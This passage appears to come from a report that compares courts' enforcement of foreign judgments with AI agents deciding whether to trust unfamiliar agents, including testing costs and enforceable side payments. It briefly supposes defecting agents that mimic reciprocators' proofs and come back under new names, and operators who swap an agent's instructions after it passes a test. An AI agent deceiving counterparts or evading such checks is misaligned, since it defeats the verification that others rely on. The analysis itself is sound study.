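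The narrower test still gives wrong results. Whincop gives the example of someone who injures another person while visiting a country. That country's courts may be the best place for a trial because the evidence is there, but the traditional rule could prevent the visitor's home country from enforcing the judgment.

American courts can also refuse to enforce a judgment because the legal system it came from lacks impartial courts or fair procedures. In *Enforcement of foreign judgments, systemic calibration, and the global law market*, Baumgartner and Whytock (2022) note that this test can exclude a judgment from a fair trial in a bad system and admit one from an unfair trial in a good system. They examined 587 American court opinions from 2000 to 2017 and found only six that explicitly refused a judgment on this ground. Yet courts were more likely to enforce judgments from countries that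 scored well on the rule of law, judicial independence and control of corruption. Explicit findings against foreign legal systems don't account for most of that pattern, and Baumgartner and Whytock suggest that the system-wide test may be unnecessary.

An AI agent could likewise check the deal instead of the other agent's disposition. For example, two agents exchanging datasets might each inspect a random sample of the other's data before releasing the rest of their own. That would reveal a worthless copy without either agent having to predict how the other generally behaves.

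They could also make defection unprofitable. In Steinitz and Gowder's example, two players get $10,000 each by cooperating, but either could get $10,001 by defecting alone, leaving the other with nothing. An enforceable agreement that moves $50 from a lone defector to the cooperator removes the incentive to defect. With the payoffs used here, a transfer of more than 2 points would have the same effect as damages of that size, so neither agent would need to test the other's disposition. Steinitz and Gowder consider such agreements unrealistic for corrupt litigation because the litigants could also bribe whoever monitors them. Agents would similarly need someone they both trusted to hold the money and decide who had defected.

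### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

This report's comparison between countries and AI agents is weakest on how stable and visible a policy is. Countries publish most of their laws, and creditors who lose in court have good reason to tell others. There are exceptions, such as the Soviet Union's secret laws and the unpublished Wuhan ruling that Xia's side could not cite in Tokyo. But an operator can routinely hide an agent's instructions, even while providing attestation of the model.

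Whincop's analysis of treaties suggests that specific promises are a partial remedy. A country can't credibly promise to limit its courts' jurisdiction unless other countries can see whether it keeps the promise. Treaties tend to list specific grounds on which courts may or may not hear a case because a vague standard of fairness would be harder to check. An agent's promise never to resell shared data would likewise be easier to verify than a promise to treat its partners well.

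A finding about a country can also stay accurate for years, since changing the law usually takes a statute or a new line of court decisions. An operator, however, can replace an agent's instructions as soon as the agent passes a test. Suppose the operator does this after every 100 meetings and each replacement requires a new test. The 7-point test described earlier would still be worth running if half of strangers are reciprocators, because it recovers the 7 points in 20 meetings, but not if 80 percent are, because it would then need 350 meetings.

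Copying helps both testers and defectors. An operator could run a copy of a counterpart's program through thousands of practice deals, which nobody can do with a country. One result might then apply to every copy, although Vaid's experiments showed that agents running the same model can behave very differently after seeing a teammate cheat. A defector can copy whatever reciprocators show to prove themselves and, unlike a country, can come back under another name if an agent catches it.

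A judge hears both sides and gives reasons, and the losing party can usually appeal. An agent deciding whether to cooperate, by contrast, is judging its own case, and the stranger it refuses may never learn why. But courts are not especially consistent. California judges gave conflicting answers about Germany, while the model judges in Glass's tournament rarely disagreed.

Software's greatest advantage may be that it can read a policy in seconds, but a fast test isn't necessarily accurate. With 90 percent reciprocators, the test in the first table loses 0.09 per meeting even if it is free.

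Easy checks are more useful if they let the agent test some strangers twice. Suppose the agent retests every stranger it was about to refuse and accepts those that pass the second time. If the errors are independent, wrongful refusals fall from 10 percent to 1 percent, while wrongful acceptances rise from 10 to 19 percent. With 90 percent reciprocators, the loss of 0.09 becomes a gain of 0.06 before testing costs. But the second test would have to work differently from the first, or the agent would probably refuse the same reciprocators again.
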